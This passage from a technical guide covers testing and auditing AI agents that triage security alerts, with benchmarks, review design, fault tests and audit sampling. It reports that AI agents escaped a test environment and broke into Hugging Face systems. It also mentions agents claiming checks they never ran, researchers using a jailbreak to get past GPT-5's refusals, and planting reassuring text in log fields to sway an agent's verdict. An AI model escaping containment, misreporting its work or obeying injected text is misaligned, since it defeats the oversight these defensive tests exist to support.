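| Permitted developer traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with a malware control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable WiFi connection | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Real | 10 | 4 |

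The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). Answering "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. The analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions (79%) on the two real threats.

Only 22 decisions (31%) combined a correct verdict with a sound explanation, according to the paper's total, though its case-by-case counts add up to 23. Some analysts just repeated the alert's name or pasted the SIEM's output. One wrote that the action "was prevented, it is OK".

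The scoring was fairly strict. An explanation had to show that the analyst understood the cause or give another analyst something useful, and analysts had only five minutes per case. A poor explanation therefore doesn't prove that the analyst guessed. Moosmann and colleagues think many of the correct verdicts came from intuition and experience, and some participants confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal.

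Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted who could explain a verdict. One of the three weakest participants was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes, and a participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the poorest reasoning. The three strongest compared several log fields, checked the SIEM against the machine inventory and looked for related events. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the inventory.

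One of the study's recorded answers may be wrong. The study counts the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but according to a footnote in the paper, the alarm was true and the machine involved should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score drops from 83% to 75%.

A sample of twelve analysts from one SOC can't establish a general human error rate, but it does show that agreement with analysts is an imperfect measure of whether a conclusion is correct. A system that was always right would have agreed with these analysts in only 83% of decisions, less than the 100% for a system that copied all their mistakes. Most of the analysts' written reasons would also have taught an agent little, which is a problem for a SOC that uses such reasons to train or correct one.

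Better-known human baselines can rest on even weaker evidence. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, compares its agent's 97.1% detection rate with 85–90% for tier-2 analysts. It attributes the human range to "SOC operational data" without naming a study, and the analysts did not work on the same cases as the agent.

### Evidence that AI help works

The aware group in Microsoft's trial raised far fewer false alarms than the control group, so the agent helped with harmless mail. Other studies report larger benefits. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts investigated simulated alerts with and without Dropzone AI, a commercial product. Those who used it finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate.

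Dropzone AI reports 148 participants, which is a respectable sample. But the study tested only Dropzone's own product, and the alliance's summary does not state who paid for the study. The headline accuracy figures also don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, which is the comparison that revealed the problem in Microsoft's trial.

The alliance reports that 94% of participants viewed AI in cybersecurity more positively afterwards. The company states on its site that they rated it "94% more positively", which describes the size of the improvement rather than the share of participants whose views improved. Neither figure measures whether analysts noticed errors.

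Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) measures careful work by how complete an investigation is and how much detail the analyst writes. These measures make sense for an analyst working alone, but when an analyst uses an AI assistant, a long and complete report may be mostly the assistant's work, so it is weak evidence of how much the analyst checked.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, which Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is a smaller study from a university SOC. It describes an agent that runs on the university's own computers with an open-weight OpenAI model. Two of the researchers, who had been working in the SOC as entry-level analysts, handled eight real tickets both by hand and with the agent. They report that using the agent took about 40% less time.

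Each ticket was easier the second time. The agent cut total time by 56% when it was used second, but by only 4% when it was used first. First attempts took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the agent, or 37% less, but with only four tickets on each side. The researchers had built the tool themselves, as they acknowledge, and they did not measure accuracy.

One ticket shows how a reviewer can help correct an agent's verdict. An alert flagged a web request as a possible SQL injection (an attempt to slip database commands into the request) because it contained the word "reverse". The agent relied on the alert and on VirusTotal's bad rating of the sender, called the case malicious and recommended isolating the server. The analyst told it to look at the actual traffic. The request was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false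 alarm.

The analyst corrected the mistake by asking for a particular record. Asking the agent whether it was sure would probably have helped much less, since GPT-4.1 did badly when it reviewed its own verdicts without new evidence.

### Designing the review

A review screen that opens with "Benign, confidence 0.95" and an approve button invites the behaviour seen in Microsoft's trial. SOCs have three main alternatives:

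| Design | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst records a verdict before seeing the agent's | Copying the agent's verdict | Every case needs a full reading |
| The screen shows the evidence before the conclusion | Accepting a summary without opening the records | The agent has chosen the evidence |
| A second analyst reviews the case independently | One person's oversight | Twice the work, and more false alarms |

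Hiding the AI's verdict until analysts have reached their own is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they see advice. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use security tools, this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, because people can still change a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

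In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made their own estimates from tissue samples and then saw an AI's advice. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, correcting 29 wrong judgements but overturning 38 correct ones. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. A SOC should therefore keep the analyst's first verdict and require the analyst to cite a specific record as the reason for any change.

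Hiding the agent's verdict from analysts works only if they can't guess it. If a queue contains only proposed dismissals, analysts know what the agent concluded. The SOC has to mix these cases with escalated ones and remove clues such as the agent's priority score.

*Showing evidence first.* According to the same summary in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking them is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. An explanation such as "no suspicious activity" is hard to check. An analyst can much more easily check "three searches of the laptop's records from 09:00 to 11:00, two with no matches and one that timed out", especially if each search opens with one click.

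The agent may still have chosen records from the wrong machine, as in the BUILD-07 example, so the analyst also needs the original alert, the address and the record that links that address to the machine. The European analysts overlooked available information, so the screen should show the machine's owner and role next to the alert.

Adding a second analyst cuts missed attacks from 17% to about 3% if both analysts have the same miss rate and their errors are independent. If the second sees the first one's "harmless" verdict and is swayed by it as much as the aware group was by the agent's, both miss about 8%. The second analyst should therefore see neither the agent's verdict nor the colleague's. A second independent analyst also adds false alarms. Analysts working alone in the trial wrongly flagged 35% of harmless emails, so at least one of two would flag about 58%. Disagreements need a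 third look or one more search, because escalating all of them would overwhelm the team.

Whichever design a SOC chooses, disagreeing with the agent should take no more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If an analyst can approve a dismissal with one click but must write a paragraph to reopen the case, the interface favours dismissal. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that difference.

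An independent reading makes the most sense when a wrong dismissal would do the most harm and the alert contains few clues, as with an unusual login to an administrator's account. For a routine website scan, evidence-first review is probably enough, and the analyst's time is better spent on unusual logins.

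## Testing a triage system before it is deployed

Before a SOC lets a system close alerts, it needs to know how many attacks the system would dismiss and how much work it would send to analysts. Live operation is a poor place to find out, because nobody reopens most of the dismissed cases. A test on cases with known answers can measure both, in six steps:

1. Collect attack-related and harmless cases, and calculate the results for a realistic share of attacks.
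2. Hide the answers from the system.
3. Give the system only the alert and let it find the evidence.
4. Score the verdict and the trace separately.
5. Run each case several times.
6. Compare the system with the SOC's present process on the same alerts.

### Choosing the cases

Attack cases can come from past incidents or from a red team, a group that attacks the organisation as an exercise. The SOC can find harmless cases by picking recent alerts at random and having two analysts investigate each one independently, since existing verdicts contain mistakes.

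Building a test set with the same share of attacks as real alerts usually takes too much work. If 0.5% of alerts are attack-related, a sample needs 20,000 alerts to include 100 of them, and investigating them all at 75 minutes each would take 25,000 hours. It's easier to test attack-related and harmless alerts separately, then adjust the results for how common each is in practice. Suppose a system dismisses 15 of 300 attack alerts (5%) and escalates 60 of 1,000 harmless ones (6%). Its precision, the share of escalated alerts that are attack-related, is 83% in the test. With 50 attack alerts and 9,950 harmless ones a day, the same error rates give about 48 correct escalations and 597 false alarms, so precision falls to about 7%.

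The attack records should still be mixed with records of normal activity, because an agent can search the surrounding alerts. A red-team attack on a network in daily use provides this background automatically.

The number of attack cases limits what a good result can prove. If a system misses none of n independent cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of attacks therefore takes about 300 independent cases without a miss. Alerts from the same attack aren't independent, though. If 300 alerts come from ten attacks, the evidence is closer to ten cases without a miss, and the true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

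### Hiding the answers

Test answers can leak through file names, alert titles, closure notes and tickets written after the event. In ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues kept the labels outside the system that the agents could search. For their benchmark, SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues renamed files, for example from "steal.pcap" to "capture.pcap". They also paraphrased the incident descriptions because the incidents came from public training websites whose solutions a model could have seen.

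To check for memorised answers, Jajodia and colleagues gave two models exercises published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% correctly, compared with 69% on the benchmark, and GPT-4o answered 37%, compared with 55%. They conclude that memorisation had little influence, partly because Claude stayed ahead. But Claude's lead doesn't rule out memorisation, since both models could have benefited from it. The newer set also had a smaller share of easy exercises, which could explain the drop equally well. A SOC can avoid this uncertainty by testing models on its own unpublished incidents.

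Past cases can also leak answers into a test, though less obviously. Elastic reports that the share of correct AI verdicts in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92%, without a change of model, after its engineers gave the agents more context. This included the rule's investigation guide and analysts' reasons for closing alerts from the same rule over the previous 30 days. Using such notes is reasonable in daily work, but in a test they must predate the case, and someone other than the analysts who wrote them should determine the right answer. Otherwise the system may get credit for repeating those analysts' mistakes.

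### Testing the whole system on its own searches

A test that supplies the relevant records leaves out the search for them, which is where many attacks are missed. GPT-5 judged 132 of 135 alerts correctly in SIABench's triage task, but the task supplied the network traffic, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have found the right traffic in a SIEM.

The SOC should test the complete product with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions it will use once deployed. In SIABench's network investigations, GPT-5 answered 88% of the questions when the software supplied them one at a time and 75% when the model received them all at once, with the same evidence in both cases.

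A model's built-in safeguards can also affect test results. GPT-5 rejected some SIABench tasks as policy violations, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such safeguards. The published scores therefore come from a setup that a SOC could hardly rely on. A SOC's own test should count refusals and record what happens to each refused alert. If the alert goes to an analyst, it takes up the analyst's time, but if it stays in a queue that nobody reads, the SOC has in effect dismissed it.

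### Scoring the verdict and the trace

A system can reach the right verdict by luck, without checking anything, and may then get later cases wrong. The scorer should therefore record separately whether the verdict was right and whether the searches supported it.

In Elastic's test of AI models, judges see the trace of every tool call and its result, but not the model's name. An answer that lacks a required tool call gets at most 6 out of 10, even if it is correct. This rule is sensible, but it combines correctness and evidence in one score. Each capability is tested with three requests. If the capability score is their average, a model that claimed a check it never ran in one request and handled the other two perfectly could still get 8.7. A SOC is better off scoring correctness and evidence separately.

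Elastic keeps crashes and timeouts out of its quality score and reports them separately, so that a model that works well but often fails to finish doesn't look average. SIABench similarly distinguishes wrong answers from abandoned questions. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 58% of the questions wrongly and gave up on 1%, while GPT-4o answered 19% wrongly and gave up on 26%. For a SOC, a model that gives up is usually safer than one that answers wrongly, provided a person then takes over the case.

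Long investigations produce more material than people can read. The winning system in Find Evil!, a competition run by the SANS Institute, made 773 tool calls across 11 computer systems in one investigation. According to the institute, the judges had no rubric for grading autonomous forensic work, and several wrote their own programs to check the entries.

A scoring program can contain errors too. Tsegai and colleagues checked theirs by confirming that the verdicts it extracted matched the published totals. They also wrote a second program that shared no code with the first, and the two gave the same result for all 6,235 investigations on whether any records had been retrieved. This was possible because the stored traces kept the error message from each rejected query and recorded empty results separately.

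### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

The same system can judge the same alert differently from one run to the next. Jajodia and colleagues ran each investigation three times with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using settings meant to make the output repeatable. The results still varied, and GPT-4o varied more on medium and hard tasks. The models didn't always use the same commands, and one wrong command could change the rest of an investigation.

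Running each alert once, as in ALERT-BENCH, can give a fair estimate of the average error rate, but it can't show which alerts the system gets right only some of the time. A SOC should therefore report both the average and how many attacks the system missed in at least one run. If three runs each miss 5% of attacks, they could all miss the same 5%, or they could miss different attacks that add up to 15%. If they miss different attacks, the SOC should look for what makes the searches vary.

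The system and the present process should judge the same alerts, since otherwise one of them may get easier ones. Most of the information about which is better comes from the alerts that only one of them judged correctly. In Tsegai and colleagues' results, AIDA caught 86 attack alerts that Direct-Prompt, the best of the five common designs, missed. The published counts imply that Direct-Prompt caught two that AIDA missed. If the two designs were equally good at catching attacks, these 88 alerts should have split about evenly.

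Even a small test can be informative if the new system and the present process judge the same alerts. Suppose the new system catches 12 attacks that the present process misses, and misses three that the present process catches. McNemar's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, which here is about 3.5% of the time. The SOC should run the test separately for attack-related and harmless alerts, because a gain on thousands of harmless alerts could hide a loss on a few attacks. It should also read the cases that only the present process caught, because these are the attacks it would start to miss after the change.

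A measure of how well the current process works has to count the attacks in alerts that nobody opens. Suppose analysts catch 80% of the attacks they investigate but leave 28% of all alerts unopened. If attacks are equally common in opened and unopened alerts, the process catches 58% of attacks (0.72 × 0.80). A new system that catches 75% of all attacks would improve on that process, even though analysts catch a larger share of the attacks they investigate.

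### What the published benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks can help a SOC decide which systems to test, but few of them measure whether a system dismisses attacks. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) has agents answer questions by querying security logs. It generates the questions from investigation graphs, which link pieces of evidence from an attack. An agent may have to follow several links to reach an answer, so the benchmark tests evidence gathering, but the agent doesn't have to decide whether an alert is worth escalating.

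| Test | What the system has to do | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | Search a SIEM, then dismiss or escalate an alert | 1,247 alerts, 18% attack-related | GPT-4.1 missed 3.1% of attack alerts with AIDA and 40–70% with common designs |
| SIABench, triage | Judge an alert from supplied network traffic | 135 alerts, 41% attack-related | GPT-5 judged 98% correctly |
| SIABench, investigation | Answer questions about supplied evidence | 25 incidents, 229 questions | Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% correctly and completed 8 incidents |
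| ExCyTIn-Bench | Answer questions by searching logs | 57 log tables, 7,542 questions | The best reward was 0.606 |
| Elastic's framework | Handle analysts' requests with working tools | 21 requests about one intrusion | Claude Opus 5 scored 9 out of 10 for both threat hunting and alert analysis |

The percentages in the table aren't comparable, because the tasks differ so much. Even within SIABench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's performance looks much better measured by questions answered correctly (82%) than by incidents completed (8 of 25). Its errors were concentrated in certain incidents, partly because later questions often depend on earlier ones. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious file can't answer questions about what the file does. If Claude's errors had been independent, it would have completed only about four incidents.

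Elastic's results are the most current, while SIABench's best models and GPT-4.1 date from 2025. But Elastic's requests all concern the same simulated intrusion, so a model that tends to call everything an attack would score well. In a separate Elastic test, models sort about 95 alerts into the eight intrusions behind them. This shows whether a model merges different attacks or splits one attack into several, but the model doesn't search for evidence.

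Elastic sells the agent it tests and chose the tasks based on that agent's features. ExCyTIn-Bench lists many Microsoft employees as authors, and Microsoft sells a SIEM and security agents. A company's own tasks may suit its products. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a buyer should repeat the test on other data.

Other benchmarks cover separate parts of the work. CyberSOCEval tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat intelligence, AuditBench tests how well a system reads preselected logs, and OpenSec tests containment. Blackard (2026) argues in *From Alert to Evidence* that an investigation usually needs more than a static summary of an alert, and so evaluates agents for forensic triage. ALERT-BENCH is the most informative benchmark for a SOC that wants to automate dismissals, but it has a serious weakness.

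### When a simple lookup beats the agent

In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules. One fires when a web server returns a 400 error, which means it couldn't process a request. The other fires when the same address causes several such errors. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample.

A program could therefore escalate every alert from these two rules and dismiss everything else without investigating. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test such a program, but its score follows from their breakdown of the alerts by rule:

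F1 = 2 × 220 ÷ (2 × 220 + 0 false alarms + 5 missed attacks) = 0.989

| Method | Missed attack alerts | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-rule lookup (calculated) | 5 | 0 | 0.989 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.958 |
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| Escalate every alert (calculated) | 0 | 1,022 | 0.306 |

The lookup has an unfair advantage over the agents, because choosing its two rules requires the answers, which the agents didn't have. The lookup's score still shows that a system can do very well on this sample without being able to tell an attack from similar harmless activity.

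On another network, the lookup would probably fail. Broken links, outdated apps and badly configured programs can cause runs of web errors. Suppose these two rules produced 1,000 of the 9,950 harmless alerts in the example SOC. Even if the lookup still caught 98% of attack alerts, its precision would fall from 100% to under 5%. An intruder who logged in with a stolen password wouldn't set off either rule, so the lookup would miss that attack. It already misses both privilege-escalation alerts in ALERT-BENCH.

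Rules that fire on both attacks and harmless activity provide the best evidence of a triage system's skill. One such rule in the sample, which reports the start of encrypted connections, produced three attack alerts and 273 harmless ones, and AIDA missed all three attacks. Three of AIDA's seven misses had an otherwise identical harmless line in the logs, so telling some of these alerts apart may require evidence from outside the alert. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks in a test on different activity, which suggests that it does more than recognise two rules, but the test data came from the same collection.

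A SOC can check its test for this weakness by fitting a simple lookup to the cases used to adjust the system, then scoring it on the test cases. If the lookup does nearly as well as the agent, the test cases are too easy. The SOC should then add to the test harmless alerts from the rules that caught attacks, and attacks from rules that usually fire on harmless activity.

### Reading a vendor's figures

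Vendors often report results from customer trials, which at least involve real alerts. Stellar Cyber, which sells automated triage, ran trials for 124 days. Its system evaluated 138,475 alerts and reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*.

Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports that the system closed 8,047 tickets as false positives, or 64% of all its verdicts, and escalated 1,875. That puts the total at about 12,600 verdicts. The escalations are 15% of this total, which matches the share that Stellar Cyber reports. But 12,600 is only 9% of 138,475.

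In its press release, Stellar Cyber applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts. That would mean about 88,600 closures, eleven times the reported number. A heading in the same release reads "64% of False Positives closed; 15% of True Positives escalated". Taken literally, the system failed to escalate 85% of real attacks, which the company surely didn't mean.

The gap could have an innocent explanation. The system may have given no verdict on most of the alerts, because by default the product analyses only cases with a severity score of 75 or more, according to Stellar Cyber's manual, *Alert Auto Triage*. Or the 12,600 may be cases with about eleven alerts each. A buyer needs to know which, because the system's workload and error rate depend on it.

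The 99.7% figure measures agreement between the system and analysts, not accuracy, and analysts who see the system's verdict first may simply adopt it, as many did in Microsoft's phishing trial.

The agreement rate also depends on how Stellar Cyber counted verdicts that analysts didn't review. The company's manual makes overriding a verdict optional and recommends looking first at alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive, though it also advises regular reviews of false positives. Suppose analysts opened only the 1,875 escalations and overrode 38 of them, and the company counted every verdict they didn't override as agreement. Agreement would then be 99.7% no matter how many attacks were among the 8,047 closed tickets. The press release doesn't explain whether the company counted this way. It calls the study independent but names no outside organisation that conducted it, and the figures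 come from reports that customers submitted.

CrowdStrike, another vendor, gives more useful figures in CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*. On real Windows alerts that it had kept out of training, its system recognised 64.8% of false positives at a precision of 98%. In other words, 2% of the alerts it labelled false positives were something else. If those were all attacks, then

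share of attacks dismissed = 0.648 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (harmless alerts ÷ attack alerts)

The system would dismiss 1.3% of attacks if half the test alerts were attacks, but 12% if only a tenth were. A buyer therefore can't judge the 98% figure without knowing what share of the alerts were attacks. It helps to ask vendors how many alerts in the test were attack-related, how many of those the system closed, and whether the people who checked the closed cases could see the system's verdict.

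### Fault tests

An ordinary test shows how a system works when its tools and data are in order. SIABench, for example, explicitly assumes that all the evidence is intact and accessible. In a real SOC, log collection fails and searches time out, so a test should also include deliberate faults. The SANS Institute quotes a comparison of AI investigation systems to cars built in a garage, which need crash tests before anyone can trust them.

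A small program between the agent and a copy of the SIEM can introduce the faults by changing what the agent receives. Each case then runs with and without the fault:

| Fault | What the agent receives | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a log source | A successful search with no rows | Checks whether the host normally sends data and doesn't treat the empty result as evidence |
| Return an error | A timeout or a refusal | Retries or uses another source, and reports the failed search |
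| Cut the result short | Half the matching rows | Compares the rows with the total count and requests the rest |
| Plant a false early finding | A note that the address belonged to the wrong computer | Checks who held the address at the time of the alert |

The tester should include both faults that affect the verdict and faults that don't. If the only sign of an intruder is a remote-control program on a laptop, removing the laptop's endpoint records makes a confident dismissal unjustified, while removing the mail logs may make no difference. Without the second kind of fault, a system that escalates whenever anything is missing would look perfect. Similarly, some of the planted findings should be true, so that a system can't pass by rejecting them all.

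For each run, the tester records whether the verdict changed and whether the report admits the gap. For attack cases where the fault removes the decisive record, there are four outcomes:

| | The report admits the gap | The report doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The system escalates | The analyst knows what to check | The analyst may think the missing source was clean |
| The system dismisses | A simple rule could block the dismissal | Nobody has a reason to look again |

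Suppose a system escalates 50 attack cases when everything works. With the endpoint records removed, it escalates 36 of them and dismisses 14. Only four of the 14 reports mention the missing records. The other ten are silent dismissals, which make up 20% of the 50 cases. A rule that blocks closure whenever a report mentions a missing source would stop the four but not the ten. To stop the ten, the software would have to detect the missing source without relying on the agent.

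Some verdicts change between runs even without a fault. If the system dismisses two of the 50 cases when it repeats them without the fault, the fault probably accounts for about 12 of the 14 dismissals. The reports from fault-free runs also need checking, because a system that ends every report with "some data may be unavailable" would seem to admit every gap without giving an analyst any information. When data is missing, the report should name the source and the time window affected.

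Testing with harmless cases shows how much extra work an outage would create for analysts. If endpoint collection fails across the example SOC for an hour and the system escalates every alert in that time, analysts get about 415 extra cases. It would be more useful for the system to send a single warning that collection has stopped and hold the affected alerts open until the records arrive. A fault test before deployment can show whether the system does this.

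Testers should also alter the content of records, because an attacker may do the same. Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at the DEF CON security conference, builds a triage agent for this purpose and divides tampering with its evidence into four types. In a SOC's own test, a red team could run an attack with a reassuring sentence in a user name or web request, then repeat it with ordinary text in that field. If the system dismisses the first version and escalates the second, the planted sentence probably caused the dismissal, though the tester should repeat both versions to rule out chance.

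## Auditing closed cases in live operation

In live operation, a SOC learns about the system's false alarms automatically, because analysts investigate escalated alerts and record which ones were harmless. If the system dismisses an attack, the case closes and usually nobody goes back to label it. In the example of 10,000 alerts a day, the five missed attacks stay among 8,960 unlabeled dismissals.

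Analysts' labels are enough to calculate precision but not the false-negative rate. If the system starts dismissing too many borderline alerts, the team at first sees only a shorter queue, and precision may even rise because fewer false alarms reach the analysts.

Another alert, a user's complaint or a call from the police may reveal a missed attack weeks later. Even then, the original case stays marked as harmless unless someone links it to the attack.

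### What to store for each case

An auditor can reconstruct a closed case only from what the system saved at the time:

| Stored item | What it lets an auditor find out |
|---|---|
| The alert as it arrived | What the system knew at the start |
| Every query, with its source, time window and time of execution | What the system could have found |
| Raw results, with the total number of matches | Whether the agent misread a record or never received it |
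| Errors, timeouts and refusals | Which checks produced no evidence |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and detection rule | Whether a change explains the mistake |
| The source record for each claim | Whether the summary has support |
| Past cases and notes that the agent retrieved | Whether an older mistake influenced this one |
| Every human change, with the name, time and reason | Whether the system or a person made the final decision |

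An ordinary agent transcript already includes part of this. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a transcript as containing the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. A SOC has to add the versions, the source record for each claim and the human changes.

The query results need to be saved along with the queries, because the same search can return something different a month later if the SIEM has deleted old records or others have arrived late. The text takes little space. AIDA, the system by Tsegai and colleagues, processed about 37,000 tokens per alert in one test, or roughly 150 kilobytes. At 10,000 alerts a day, that comes to about 1.5 gigabytes daily, though large raw results would add to it. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete the saved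 files.

Traces can also have gaps, and a SOC can test for them. A good example is an investigation of AI agents rather than of alerts. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs the agents' actions from about 1,300 transcripts.

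To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a message board the agents had used. A model searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages and the probable author of six more, but couldn't trace the last one. A SOC can do the same by drawing 100 searches from the SIEM's own query log and looking for each in the stored traces. If one of the 100 is missing, the true share of missing searches could be almost 5%.

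### Auditing one closed case

In this invented case, an alert fires at 22:14 because a payroll clerk's account has logged in from a particular country for the first time. The system closes the alert at 22:16 with the note "Clerk is travelling. No unusual activity after the login."

Two people share the audit so that one of them can reach a verdict without knowing the original one. That auditor gets only the alert and access to the logs. The other works through the trace of the original investigation and checks its claims. If only one auditor is available, they have to reach their own verdict before reading the trace.

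| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Rerun each search and compare it with the stored result | A search of the mailbox from 22:14 to 23:14 returned nothing at the time but returns three records now |
| Check each claim against its source | A calendar entry supports "travelling", but "no unusual activity" rests only on the empty mailbox search |
| List relevant sources that the agent didn't search | Sign-in approvals on the clerk's phone, and details of the device that logged in |
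| Compare the fresh verdict with the old one | The first auditor escalated the alert, because someone set up a rule at 22:31 that forwards invoices to an outside address |
| Locate the first wrong step | At 22:15 the agent searched a window that ended at 23:14 |

The agent had searched before the events happened. Without the stored result, the auditor would see three records and assume the agent had misread them. The team might then add a warning about forwarding rules to the prompt, which wouldn't help an agent that never saw the rule.

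The right fix is a simple program that either rejects any search whose time window ends after the search runs, or repeats the search before the case closes. The team can also check the stored traces for other cases closed with the same flaw. These cases are likely to include more missed attacks than a random sample of the same size.

Auditors will often agree that an alert was harmless but find that the system had no good grounds for closing it. They should count these cases separately. Unsupported closures are probably much more common than missed attacks, so a modest sample can measure their rate. If 36 of 300 audited closures relied on a search that failed or was never run, the true share among all closures is probably between 8% and 16%. A rise in that share may be an early sign that the system will miss attacks, even if auditors haven't found any missed attacks yet.

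### How many cases to open

Suppose auditors draw 300 closed cases at random over several weeks from the example SOC, where 5 of every 8,960 closures are attacks. The chance that they find none is

(1 − 5 ÷ 8,960)³⁰⁰ ≈ 85%

Auditing 300 closed cases at 75 minutes each takes 375 hours and will most likely find no errors. A clean result is poor evidence that the system works, because a system that dismisses every alert has a closed-case error rate of 0.5% and would pass the same audit 22% of the time.

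For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack, the chance of finding none has to fall to 5%. If p is the closed-case error rate and n the number of cases,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the example, n is about 5,370 cases, or 6,700 hours of work. A SOC with 100 alerts a day and the same proportions would have to reread every closure for two months.

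Turned around, this is the rule of three, the same 3 ÷ n limit that applies to tests before deployment. After 300 clean cases, the limit is 1%. With 8,960 closures a day, the system could still be missing up to 90 attacks a day while catching only 45, so its false-negative rate could be as high as two thirds. Auditors should state the limit as missed attacks per day, next to the number caught, because "under 1%" alone doesn't show how large a share of attacks the system could be missing.

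If the sample contains one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two errors it becomes 6.3.

These calculations assume that auditors recognise every attack they open, but the European analysts who judged cases without AI were right in only 79% of their decisions on real threats. If auditors miss a fifth of the attacks, 300 cases provide about as much information as 240 judged perfectly, and the limit after a clean audit rises to 1.25%. If auditors also wrongly flag 1% of harmless closures, a sample of 300 produces about three false alarms and, on average, 0.17 real finds. A second auditor should therefore confirm every find before anyone counts it.

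### Sampling more where errors are likely

Auditors can find more errors with the same effort by using stratified sampling, which here means dividing closed cases into groups and drawing more from the riskier ones. Useful groups include cases where no search returned a record, cases involving important machines or accounts, and cases from detection rules that fire on both attacks and harmless activity.

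ALERT-BENCH provides some evidence for the first group. In it, attacks made up 18% of the dismissals without any retrieved records but, by the published counts, about 9% of those with records. The gap may differ in other systems.

In the following example, an invented split of the 8,960 daily closures puts three of the five missed attacks among 600 closures without records, one among 360 closures on important accounts, and one among the remaining 8,000. The table compares three ways to choose 300 cases over several weeks:

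| | Same share from every group | Mixed | Mostly risky groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures without records | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| Important accounts | 12 | 50 | 90 |
| All other closures | 268 | 150 | 30 |
| Chance of finding a missed attack | 15% | 48% | 69% |
| Missed attacks per day implied by one find among "all other closures" | 30 | 53 | 267 |

The last row shows that concentrating on the risky groups makes the estimate for the largest group unreliable. With only 30 cases sampled from that group's 8,000 daily closures, one missed attack found by chance would suggest 267 a day, and finding none would reveal almost nothing about the rest. The mixed design is a sensible compromise for a SOC that wants both to find errors and to estimate how many there are.

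To estimate the total, auditors have to weight each group by its size:

missed attacks per day = sum over all groups of (daily closures in the group × errors found ÷ cases audited)

If the design in the last column finds only one error, and it is among the 180 closures without records, the weighted estimate is 600 × 1 ÷ 180, or about 3.3 missed attacks a day. Without weighting, the estimate from one error in 300 cases would be 30 a day, because the sample contains a much larger share of risky cases than the SOC's ordinary work does.

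The auditors should draw the cases themselves from the complete list of closures. If the team that runs the system selects them, it may leave out the cases it didn't think of.

### Other ways to find missed attacks

Random samples are the only method here that can estimate the overall rate for all closures, but they find few errors. Other methods find more, each with its own blind spot:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
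|---|---|---|
| Random sample of closures | Any kind of missed attack that raised an alert | Most errors, if they are rare |
| Planted test attacks | Failures on the kinds of attack planted | Failures on every other kind |
| Independent rerun of closed cases | Errors that the second system doesn't share | Errors that both systems make |
| Threat hunting | Intrusions with signs that the hunters look for, including some that raised no alert | Intrusions with unfamiliar signs |
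| Look-back after a confirmed incident | Earlier alerts from the same attack that the SOC dismissed | Attacks that nobody ever discovers |

#### Planted attacks

When the SOC plants test attacks, it knows the right answer beforehand, so it can measure the false-negative rate directly. If the system escalates every one of 30 independent test attacks, its false-negative rate for attacks of that kind is at most about 10%. To establish the same limit from closed cases, auditors in the example SOC would have to review 5,370 of them without finding an error.

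A test attack can be a harmless version of a real technique, such as logging in to a test account from abroad and then creating a forwarding rule. This leaves real records for the agent to find. Inserting only an alert into the queue is easier, but the logs will contain no trace of an attack, so dismissing the alert might be reasonable.

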